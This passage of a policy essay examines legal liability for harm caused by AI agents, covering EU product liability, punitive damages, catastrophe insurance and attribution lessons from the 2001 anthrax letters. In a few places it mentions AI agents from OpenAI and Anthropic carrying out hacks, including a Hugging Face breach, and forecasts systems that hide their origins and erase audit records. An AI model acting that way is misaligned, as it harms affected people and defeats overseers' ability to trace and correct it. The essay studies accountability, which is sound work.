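The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. Businesses are nervous about the presumptions.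 Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that an industry group has asked the European Commission for guidance on how courts should apply them.

### Delays in national law

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, which means writing it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted where all 27 stood a little under four months before the deadline:

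| Progress | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3 | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12 | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | 7 | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | 5 | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

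More states have probably finished since then, as Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expected to pass their laws in the autumn. But Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not even published a draft five days before the deadline, although its government had indicated it would be on time.

Delay matters because an injured person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. She would have to rely on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or try to sue the state for missing the deadline.

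National laws will also differ in some respects. The directive lets a manufacturer avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of AI systems with unpredictable behaviour are likely to try this defence. Reed Smith notes that Germany will keep it for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

### A claim after the blackout

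Suppose the grid company buys a new controller from a German software company in 2028, in a country that has transposed the directive. In January 2029, one of its engineers writes a specification and forgets to include the line limit. The lines overheat and the town loses power. A woman suffers brain damage when her ventilator stops, and a baker loses €20,000 worth of frozen stock.

The directive gives the baker no claim, because he used the stock only for his business. The woman can sue the software company without proving that it was careless, but she still has to prove that the controller was defective. The company will reply that it did exactly what the engineer asked.

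Her best answer is that forgetting a line limit is a foreseeable mistake, and that the public can reasonably expect a grid controller to reject a specification without one or apply a safe default. If the court agrees, the software company must compensate her in full, because the engineer's mistake does not reduce its liability to her. The company may recover part of the money from the grid company if national law allows it.

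Strict liability therefore gives the software company a reason to build a generic backstop into its product. The engineer's own reasons to be careful hardly change, since the directive does not make him liable. The woman could sue several parties:

| Possible defendant | Legal basis | What she must prove, besides her injury |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Product Liability Directive | The controller was defective and caused the injury |
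| Developer of an AI model inside the controller | Product Liability Directive | The model was defective, made the controller defective and so caused the injury |
| Grid company | Usually national fault law | It was careless, or is responsible for the engineer's carelessness, and this caused the injury |
| Engineer | National fault law | He was careless and this caused the injury |

If the software company were outside the EU, she could also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

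She would ask the software company for its logs, the specification the controller accepted, any warnings it displayed and the results of earlier safety tests. But if the controller runs on the grid company's computers, the most useful logs may be there too. The directive requires disclosure only from the defendant and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

Italy has gone further than the directive requires. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts order an opponent or a third party to produce system logs and information about human oversight. If an opponent refuses without good reason to produce documentation required by the AI Act, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. A third party that refuses faces a penalty of only €1,500 to €10,000, so the woman would do better to sue the grid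 company too, which would make it an opponent.

She would still have to prove fault in her claim against the grid company, because the decree creates no new strict liability. It does presume causation where the damage results from a breach of the AI Act. But the Act does not require a specification to include a line limit, so she would need to find some other breach, such as inadequate human oversight.

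### What happens when the log is missing

If the software company has the log and refuses a court order to produce it, the court must presume that the controller was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise.

The same presumption applies if the controller had no means of keeping a log that the law required. This example comes from the directive's recitals and applies only where there is a legal duty to log. The directive started to apply almost a year before the AI Act's logging rules for electricity supply, so a controller that enters the market between those dates may have no log and still comply with the AI Act.

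The logs may no longer exist when the woman sues. She has three years to bring her claim, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to hold liable. The companies may have to keep their logs for only six months, so if she sues after two years, both may have lawfully deleted theirs 18 months earlier. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so the software company could argue that it has withheld nothing. She would then have to persuade the court that proof had become excessively difficult and that a defect was likely. The directive provides no presumption against the software company if the grid company deleted its log too early.

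An edited log could be worse for her than a missing one. If the software company deletes the line showing that the controller detected the missing limit and kept running, it can hand over the rest and appear to have complied with the court's order. Unless the log is tamper-evident, she may be unable to discover the deletion. The rules therefore penalise a company more reliably for openly refusing to disclose a log than for skilfully falsifying one, which is a good reason to require tamper-evident logs.

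### Authors outside the listed roles

A specification is not itself a product, because the directive does not treat information as one. Its author can be liable under the directive only if they are also a manufacturer or another business the directive lists, such as an importer.

Under the directive, a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. In the original grid example, an AI system designed the controller from the company's specification. If the company then put that controller into service, the missing limit could be a defect in its own product, for which it could be strictly liable. This is the most direct way the directive could make a specification's author liable, though courts have not yet tested it, and the liability would fall on the company rather than the engineer who wrote the specification.

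An author who substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer. Rewriting the controller's safety code might be a substantial modification, but giving the controller a new specification probably would not be, because its maker expected people to use it that way.

Article 25 of the AI Act similarly makes a company a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes the system high-risk. A grid company that told a general office assistant to protect power lines would acquire a provider's duties, including logging. But a careless specification for a controller that already runs the grid doesn't change the controller's purpose.

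The rules are even less useful against a malicious author. A contractor who tells an agent to black out a town will not keep logs for a regulator. Criminal law and national fault law apply to him, as they did before either EU law existed.

Both laws also only partly cover systems in development. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system enters the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI might try this defence for the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face breach. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is nevertheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' hacks.

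### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue under national fault law. Courts could have ordered the providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that one of them was at fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The woman could have used these rules against the grid company in any member state, not just in Italy, but she would still have had to prove that the company was careless.

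The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. It had said in its work programme for that year that it foresaw no agreement on the text. Stanciuc reports that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another Socialist, Brando Benifei, about how hard it is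 to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI system.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. The AI Act gives victims no right to damages, so it cannot replace a liability law, though there is some merit in seeing how the new rules work before adding more.

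The Product Liability Directive already treats defective AI much like a defective phone charger, so the charger comparison is a weaker argument for a new law than it seems. A stronger argument is that the directive doesn't cover cases such as careless use, models still being tested and financial losses to businesses. The 2022 proposal would have helped mainly with careless use. Van Sparrentak's demand that the law cover testing goes further and would be more relevant to the Hugging Face breach.

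Cross-border harm would remain difficult to handle under either approach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that national liability systems suit such harm poorly, because the parties may disagree about which court should hear the case and which country's law applies. The Product Liability Directive partly solves this for foreign manufacturers by letting victims sue an importer or representative in the EU. But a foreign author can send an agent its task over the internet without using an importer or representative, so victims may have neither to sue.

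## Punitive damages and nuclear insurance as answers to uninsurable harm

A victim who sues the right author may still find that the author cannot pay. Some possible harms are so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would fully cover them. Economists who study law have therefore asked when the threat of damages makes an activity safe enough, and when the government should regulate it directly.

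### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares liability with regulation, in which a public authority sets rules before any accident happens. He identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

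Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the injurer, which makes sense if the injurer knows the risk best. The grid company's engineers may know that one of their lines is old and should carry no more than 90 megawatts, whereas a national rule might allow 100. But an author often knows less than the developer about how an AI system will behave, and nobody has accident statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened. Even an author who understands the danger may be malicious and want the harm to occur.

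Authors escape lawsuits when victims cannot trace them, or when each victim loses too little to bother suing. An author who expects a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit expects to pay only a tenth of the cost of the harm. A court could correct this by multiplying damages by ten, but the author would then owe $500 million for a $50 million blackout and be less likely to be able to pay.

Liability usually costs less than reviewing every specification in advance, because courts deal only with the cases that go wrong. Suppose authors submit a million specifications a day, a review costs $50, and one specification in a million causes $1 million of damage. Reviewing them all would cost $50 million a day to prevent about $1 million of harm. Review can be worthwhile if a regulator can identify the dangerous specifications. If 100 of them control power grids, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing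 a $50 million blackout, their total expected loss is $500,000. Expert reviews of those 100 at $1,000 each would cost $100,000.

Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on activities that lead to typical accident claims, while the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. By that reasoning, a request for concert tickets can be left to liability, but a specification for a power grid also needs direct rules.

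*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators don't know enough about each risk and injurers don't expect to pay for all the harm they cause. A regulator could require every grid specification to include a line limit, and the threat of damages would give the company with the old line a reason to choose 90 megawatts.

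### What an author with $1 billion has to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how the judgment-proof problem changes an injurer's choices. The gap between the harm and what the injurer can lose becomes enormous in a catastrophe. Imagine a task with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. The author is a company with $1 billion in assets. The expected losses are

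- for the public: 0.000001 × $10 trillion = $10 million
- for the author: 0.000001 × $1 billion = $1,000

A $1 million review that halved the risk would be worth $5 million to the public but only $500 to the author, so the author would not buy it. The author would also run the task for a profit of $100,000, even though the public's expected loss is $10 million. In Shavell's own example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear power station because it could never pay the billions that an accident might cost.

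He shows that a negligence rule can sometimes do better than strict liability. Suppose an injurer with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, and a $2,000 precaution would cut the probability from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it saves $5,000 in expected harm. Under strict liability it saves the injurer only 5 per cent of $30,000, or $1,500, so the injurer skips it. Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes the precaution owes nothing. Taking it therefore saves the injurer 10 per cent of $30,000, or $3,000, so the injurer takes it.

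This advantage disappears in the catastrophic case, because complete freedom from liability is worth only $1,000 to the author, far less than the review costs.

Authors are also unlikely to solve the problem by buying insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. The threat of prison doesn't depend on a person's assets, but Shavell points out that prison is expensive for society to impose.

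### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way to collect the missing $10 million in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or bankrupts the defendant, but the same carelessness may cause smaller accidents that the defendant can pay for. Weil would have courts add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when such an accident reveals that the defendant was taking an uninsurable risk.

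If a revealing accident has probability q and the missing expected loss is L, the punitive award D must satisfy

q × D = L

If expected liability falls $10 million short and the chance of an accident that reveals the risk is one in a thousand, punitive damages for each such accident must be $10 billion. An author who could pay that much would face an expected loss of $10 million from running the task, and so would be willing to spend $1 million on the review.

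The calculation assumes that smaller accidents usually come first, but some dangers may give no such warning, for instance if a system fails only in circumstances that are already catastrophic. The calculation also assumes that the same precautions reduce both the smaller accidents and the risk of catastrophe. If a cheap filter halved the number of small accidents but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the author's expected punitive damages would still fall from $10 million to $5 million.

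Courts must also be able to estimate the risk. If the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe were one in 100,000, the award should be $100 billion. At one in ten million, it should be $1 billion. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. After the breach of Hugging Face, for example, a court applying Weil's idea would have to decide how likely similar agents were to do something far worse.

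American law would have to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would allow them without either. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss are rarely constitutional. For an accident that did $50 million of damage, Weil's formula calls for $10 billion, or 200 times the loss, while nine times the loss would be $450 million. The Court has sometimes considered the harm the defendant's conduct could have caused, which supports Weil's approach somewhat, but an award that large would still be difficult to defend.

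Finally, the defendant has to be able to pay. The author with $1 billion can pay at most a tenth of the award, so the expected cost of a revealing accident is about $1 million. That is still a thousand times the original $1,000 and might be enough to persuade the author to pay for a cheaper review. If the chance of a revealing accident were one in a hundred, the award would need to be only $1 billion. Weil's scheme therefore works best for dangers that cause frequent, moderate accidents, and for the few AI companies rich enough to pay very large awards. Compulsory insurance could help poorer defendants pay, although some American states do not allow insurance against punitive damages.

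### The Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry has had a different solution since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because a single accident could bankrupt them. Under the Act, the operator of a large reactor must buy a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all large American reactors contribute up to a set amount per reactor. The two layers of coverage totaled roughly $16 billion in 2024, and the Act caps liability at about that amount. Congress has promised to consider further compensation for losses above the cap, but victims have no guarantee of it.

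*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar regime for developers of the most capable AI models. It would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning only the developer would have to pay, even if others had contributed. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not encourage carelessness. A company's assets already act as a cap, so a legal cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes the company pay for more of the harm it causes. Without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive. He also expects that a cap far above $200 billion or so would not make companies much more careful and would mostly reduce AI development.

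The schemes produce very different incentives for the task with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm:

| Source of payment | Maximum payment | Chance of having to pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own assets | $1 billion | One in a million | $1,000 |
| Cover as large as the nuclear scheme's | $16 billion | One in a million | $16,000 |
| Cover up to a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | One in a million | $200,000 |
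| Weil's punitive damages, from an author with $1 billion | $1 billion | One in a thousand | $1 million |
| Weil's punitive damages, paid in full | $10 billion | One in a thousand | $10 million |

Even a $200 billion policy covers only 2 per cent of the expected harm. Weil's proposal comes closer because it charges for accidents that are a thousand times more likely. A fair comparison would also include the smaller disasters that a $200 billion policy could cover in full, where insurance would do much better.

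Sharing the cost among operators weakens the link between an accident and the company that caused it. An operator with one reactor out of about 95 pays roughly 1 per cent of the shared layer, whether the accident was at its own plant or another's. The advantage is that every operator has a reason to care how the others behave. Trout describes how the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practice. It once took warnings that a chief executive had ignored to his company's board and the nuclear regulator, which led to his dismissal.

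The nuclear record is limited evidence for insurance. The federal regulator also licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors at the plants, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety is due to insurers. No American accident has required the shared payments, and the worst, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $70 million. Trout says insurance cannot fully substitute for regulation.

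Exclusive liability would also conflict with holding authors answerable for their specifications. If an engineer's specification led to a catastrophe, the developer's insurer would pay, and the engineer's company would owe the victims nothing. Trout justifies this by arguing that users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. The argument is persuasive for someone who asks an AI for concert tickets, but less so for a company that writes specifications for a power grid and could have had them reviewed.

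### Would insurers make anybody more careful?

Insurance can reduce care because someone who is fully insured no longer pays for accidents, a problem called moral hazard. Shavell shows that under compulsory insurance, customers take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and set premiums accordingly, but fully insured customers take none if insurers cannot.

Suppose an electricity company with $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its staff, better training will not lower the premium. Without the policy, the company would have at least some reason to train them better, because it could lose its own $200 million in an accident.

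An insurer could check whether the grid company's mandates include line limits, how many forbidden calls its agents attempt, and whether engineers approve requests too quickly to have read them. The signed specifications and tamper-evident logs in earlier proposals would help with these checks even if no case reached court. Insurers would still find AI harder to inspect than a reactor, which stays in one place, because developers update their models every few weeks and authors write new specifications every day.

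*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, inspected customers, funded research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have charged too little to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good with catastrophic risks, which market pressure does little to control and people often judge poorly. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and a premium makes them pay now for a remote possibility of harm.

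Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks from a few major developers. Ideally, a single specialised insurer would provide the cover, perhaps one that the developers owned jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject, though he says it did not fund the research.

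Nobody could extend this arrangement to every specification author, because an insurer can send specialists to a handful of laboratories but not to millions of people who give instructions to agents. The government could instead require authors to have minimum assets, but Shavell points out that this excludes people who could afford to pay for the expected harm. A chemical plant might have an expected loss of $100,000 and a worst case of several million. Requiring $2 million in assets would stop some owners who would willingly pay the $100,000.

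### Verifiable agent insurance

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatic payouts for much smaller harms. The company that provides an agent promises that the agent will follow certain rules and sets money aside in advance. A user who can show that the agent broke a rule receives a fixed sum without going to court.

The provider writes each rule as a test that software can apply to the agent's record of tool calls. For the grid agent, the test might check whether any call set a line above 100 megawatts. The provider registers the rule, a payout (say, $5,000) and a reserve (say, $50,000) in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and releases the money under fixed conditions. A blockchain is a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite, so the provider cannot quietly change the promise later.

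During each session, software signs a hash of the record after every entry, sends it to the user, and periodically posts hashes to the blockchain. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small deposit, and the provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks the record against the hashes and applies the test. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and recovers the deposit; otherwise the provider keeps the deposit. A provider that has lost or altered the record automatically loses the case. This gives providers a stronger incentive to preserve evidence than the EU's rebuttable presumption does.

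In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6 per cent. When Hua and colleagues changed two of the test environments so that events such as the user's approval appeared as structured data, the figure rose to 79.8 per cent. The system wrongly reported a violation in about 7 per cent of runs without one.

The averages combine very different results. The system caught 93 per cent of successful attacks in AgentDojo, where the researchers could write promises with the attackers' goals in mind. A real provider would not know in advance which link an attacker planned to send. In a customer service test with more varied rules, the system caught 18 per cent of runs with violations, and 60 per cent after the changes.

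The scheme is cheap for everyday mistakes. Keeping the records costs less than a cent per session, and a guaranteed payout may be worth more to a customer than a lawsuit. But the scheme is inadequate for larger harms. A $5,000 payout would cover one ten-thousandth of the losses from a $50 million blackout, and ten claims would empty the reserve. Despite its name, the scheme is more like a deposit than insurance. The provider puts up its own money and doesn't share the risk with anyone, so it would have to set aside $10 trillion to cover $10 trillion in losses.

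The money also goes to the wrong person if the author is malicious. Only people registered in the session can claim, so the residents of a blacked-out town would get nothing, while a user who tricked the agent into breaking its promise could collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user does. Their scheme makes providers answerable to users, but the town needs someone to hold users responsible for harm to the public.

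### Ball's case against relying on lawsuits

The policy researcher Dean Ball objects to using lawsuits to make AI developers pay for the harm their models cause. Two of his essays, which Steve Omohundro summarises in *Regulating AGI*, describe how American liability law expanded from the 1970s, with many harmful side effects. Omohundro adds that cases can take years and that untrained jurors may reach unpredictable verdicts.

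This criticism is especially serious for Weil's proposal, since a jury that struggles to value a broken leg would have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk. Congress could give the estimate to an expert agency, but an agency that could estimate the risk reliably could charge the author $10 million before the task began. The best argument for waiting for an accident is that accidents help to show which authors were careless.

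Delay is a weaker objection if insurance is compulsory, because the author has to pay a premium before starting, even though a victim may wait ten years for a verdict. Strict liability would also shorten trials, because the parties would not have to argue about whether the defendant had been careful.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that met a high standard of safety. Certification would be voluntary and would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball opposes leaving misuse entirely to the police. If agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, he argues, pursuing each culprit afterwards would overwhelm law enforcement, and the developer would have had little reason to prevent the crimes.

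Ball's plan would make it more important to identify authors. If a contractor used a certified company's agent to black out a town, the victims could often sue only the contractor, who might have little money to pay them. Ball could answer that there would be fewer victims if certification made agents harder to misuse. That would depend on how strict the certifiers were. Developers would choose among them, so a certifier might attract more business by setting looser requirements. Ball includes safeguards against this, along with government oversight.

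### Open models and missing authors

All of these schemes except Ball's certification depend on identifying whose system caused the harm. Omohundro argues that liability is useless without this identification, and that freely downloadable models will often make it impossible. Meta has reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, which people can modify on ordinary gaming hardware. An attacker can use such a model anonymously or leave evidence that points to someone else. Omohundro expects more capable systems to be able to hide their origins and erase audit records.

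The required penalties are even larger when some authors can't be traced. If investigators could identify only one author in 20, Weil's $10 billion award would have to rise to $200 billion. The author with $1 billion would then face an expected penalty of $50,000, even if the award were larger still.

One reply is to hold the publisher of the model responsible, since investigators may recognise a model even if they cannot find its user. Shavell notes that extending liability to another party reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and can control the injurer. A publisher has assets, but it loses control once people have downloaded the model. It could still test the model more thoroughly before publishing, or decide not to publish. The drawback, as with the AI Agent Accountability Act, is that companies might stop publishing capable models. Ball argued in 2025 that the benefits of open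 models probably outweighed their additional risks at the time.

Omohundro's partial answer is a provenance record, a signed history of who made a model and who changed it. Nobody can force people to keep such records on their own computers, but most harm requires the model to act on something outside them, and the owner of that system or device can refuse access. Cloud companies could sign records for the models they host, and makers of drones and robots could block control by any model without one. As with mandates and logged specifications, an attacker could avoid the check by breaking directly into a control system.

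He would rather prevent harm than trace it, using a "provable contract", a set of rules that hardware and software enforce by checking a mathematical proof that a proposed action complies. This approach has the same problems with specification and world models as guaranteed-safe AI, because somebody still has to write rules that cover the harm.

Victims can sometimes receive compensation without a defendant. Some American states have funds that pay people injured by uninsured drivers, and Shavell suggests publicly financed insurance for victims of injurers who cannot pay. A levy on AI companies could finance a similar fund. It could pay for the care of a patient whose ventilator stopped in a blackout, even if the police never found out who wrote the specification. That author would pay nothing with or without the levy.

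## The 2001 anthrax letters: attribution after a biological attack

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to two US senators and several news organisations, and five people died. The text of the letters suggested that Islamist extremists had written them, and two of the envelopes gave a fictitious school as the return address. Investigators took almost seven years to build a case against one man, and he died before prosecutors could charge him.

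### The investigation

At least 22 people caught anthrax, half by inhaling it and half through the skin, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). All five who died had inhaled it. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. The letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one large sorting centre stayed closed until March 2005.

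The attacker sent the letters in two batches, postmarked 18 September and 9 October. Doctors mistook the first skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. The authorities had no reason to suspect an attack until early October, when two employees of a Florida publisher fell ill with inhaled anthrax. They did not know whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person was responsible.

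A task force spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 people on six continents and investigated more than 1,000 possible suspects. Much of this work produced nothing useful. The envelopes were postmarked at a sorting centre that served 625 street mailboxes, and investigators swabbed nearly all of the mailboxes before they found the right one, in Princeton, New Jersey, in August 2002. They compared the letters with samples from photocopiers in or near laboratories that held the same strain of anthrax, and found no match. The only human DNA on the envelopes came from an FBI technician.

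That same August, the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland from 1997 to 1999. He had access to the same strain there, and he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. But he had a persistent infection that would explain the prescriptions. The FBI eventually ruled him out, and in 2008 the government agreed to pay him a settlement worth about $5.8 million over leaks to the press.

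In 2007, investigators concluded that the anthrax descended from a single flask, labelled RMR-1029, at the army institute. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher, had created and maintained the batch. By the summer of 2008, prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment against him for using a weapon of mass destruction. Ivins knew this, and took his own life that July. The department closed the case in February 2010 after concluding that he had acted alone. Because there was no trial, his lawyers never had the chance to challenge the evidence in court.

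### What the genetic evidence could show

All the letters contained a laboratory strain called Ames, which researchers around the world kept. Scientists found that the bacteria in the letters included several rare genetic variants. The FBI collected samples of Ames from many laboratories and tested them for the same variants, and the tests led to a flask labeled RMR-1029. The Justice Department said this evidence had conclusively identified the flask as the parent of the material in the letters.

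The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to examine the scientific work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link weaker than the department had stated. The results were consistent with the flask as the source, but the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Some of the same mutations might have arisen independently in another stock, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. The instructions for taking samples were also too imprecise to ensure that every laboratory took them the same way.

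The review does not clear Ivins, because the committee did not examine the police work and took no position on anyone's guilt. In its case against him, the department had also argued that very few researchers in the country had the necessary skill, but the committee found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the attacker had needed.

A genetic match identifies a flask, much as a digital signature identifies a key. Investigators still have to find out who used it.

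### Access records and the log that did not exist

Investigators relied on ordinary records for that. They listed the people with access to the laboratory in the days before each mailing, then checked their alibis, notebooks and emails. Ivins had been alone in the laboratory late at night and at the weekend just before both mailings. He had not worked such hours before, did not do so afterwards, and could not give investigators a good explanation. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of his night hours and a page from one of his notebooks.

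These records show that Ivins was near the flask, but not what he did there. He also controlled some of the evidence. A few months after the attacks, he tested his workplace for anthrax without permission, found it only in his own area, cleaned it up and told nobody. When the FBI collected samples in 2002, he supplied material from his own flask that the department considers questionable, although the National Research Council found the genetic support for this suspicion weaker than the department had claimed.

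If the institute had started a tamper-evident log in October 1997, when Ivins created the batch, the lock on the flask's storage unit would have added an entry each time somebody opened the unit. Not even the flask's keeper could have removed an entry later without detection. Once the scientists had identified the flask, investigators could have used the log to list the people who had handled it.

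Even with the log, the investigation would have taken most of the seven years, because investigators could not have known which flask's entries to check until the genetic tests were ready. The log would also not have recorded why someone opened a lock, and since Ivins was entitled to handle his own flask, an innocent visit and a guilty one would have left the same entry. Nobody can keep an exact count of bacteria, so a small theft might not show up in the inventory either.

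The log entries would have been more useful if someone had read them at the time. A supervisor who noticed several unusual nights in mid-September 2001 could have asked about them before the second mailing, and possibly before the first. A rule against working alone with dangerous stocks would have been simpler and would not have required anyone to read a log.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

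Commercial suppliers now make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. The order is a specification, much like an instruction to an AI system.

Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a responsible DNA supplier first checks whether an order contains sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If it does, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Suppliers can also keep a record of each order, so if somebody misuses DNA that passed the checks, investigators can read the organism's genome and ask suppliers who ordered matching sequences.

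Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, describes the industry's voluntary rules as largely an honour system. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier may win customers by skipping it. He also warns that screening against lists of known threats will become less reliable as AI produces designs less like anything in nature.

On 5 November 2026, the United States tightened its rules on synthetic DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) sets out the previous framework, from 2024, which asked suppliers to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders and keep records, but only required them to attest that they were doing so. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic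 DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

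The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover buyers without federal funding, so a private company or an individual can still use a supplier that screens nobody. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would extend screening to the whole market, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the next Congress to combine it with a similar House bill. A coalition that includes the heads of major AI companies and some of their critics supports compulsory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

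The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it, so European suppliers still mostly screen by choice. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

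Eight years is much longer than the six months for which the EU's AI Act may require companies to keep logs, but the anthrax case suggests that it is not overly cautious. An eight-year rule would have let the institute discard its record of the flask's creation from October 2005, about two years before investigators knew that the flask mattered. A record from September 2001 would have lasted until September 2009, 14 months after Ivins died.

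### Tracing an engineered organism to its maker

Order records are little help if the attacker didn't buy from a supplier that kept them. The organism itself may then be the best evidence. Genetic engineers tend to reuse familiar designs, and software can learn to link those designs to particular laboratories. In a public competition whose results appeared in 2022, the best programs put the correct laboratory among their top ten guesses more than 90 per cent of the time.

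That result is encouraging, but the programs were tested on sequences that laboratories had openly shared, and they chose among laboratories whose earlier work they had been trained on, whereas an attacker may have published nothing. Even a correct answer identifies only a laboratory, not a person, which is about as far as the anthrax investigators had got in 2007.

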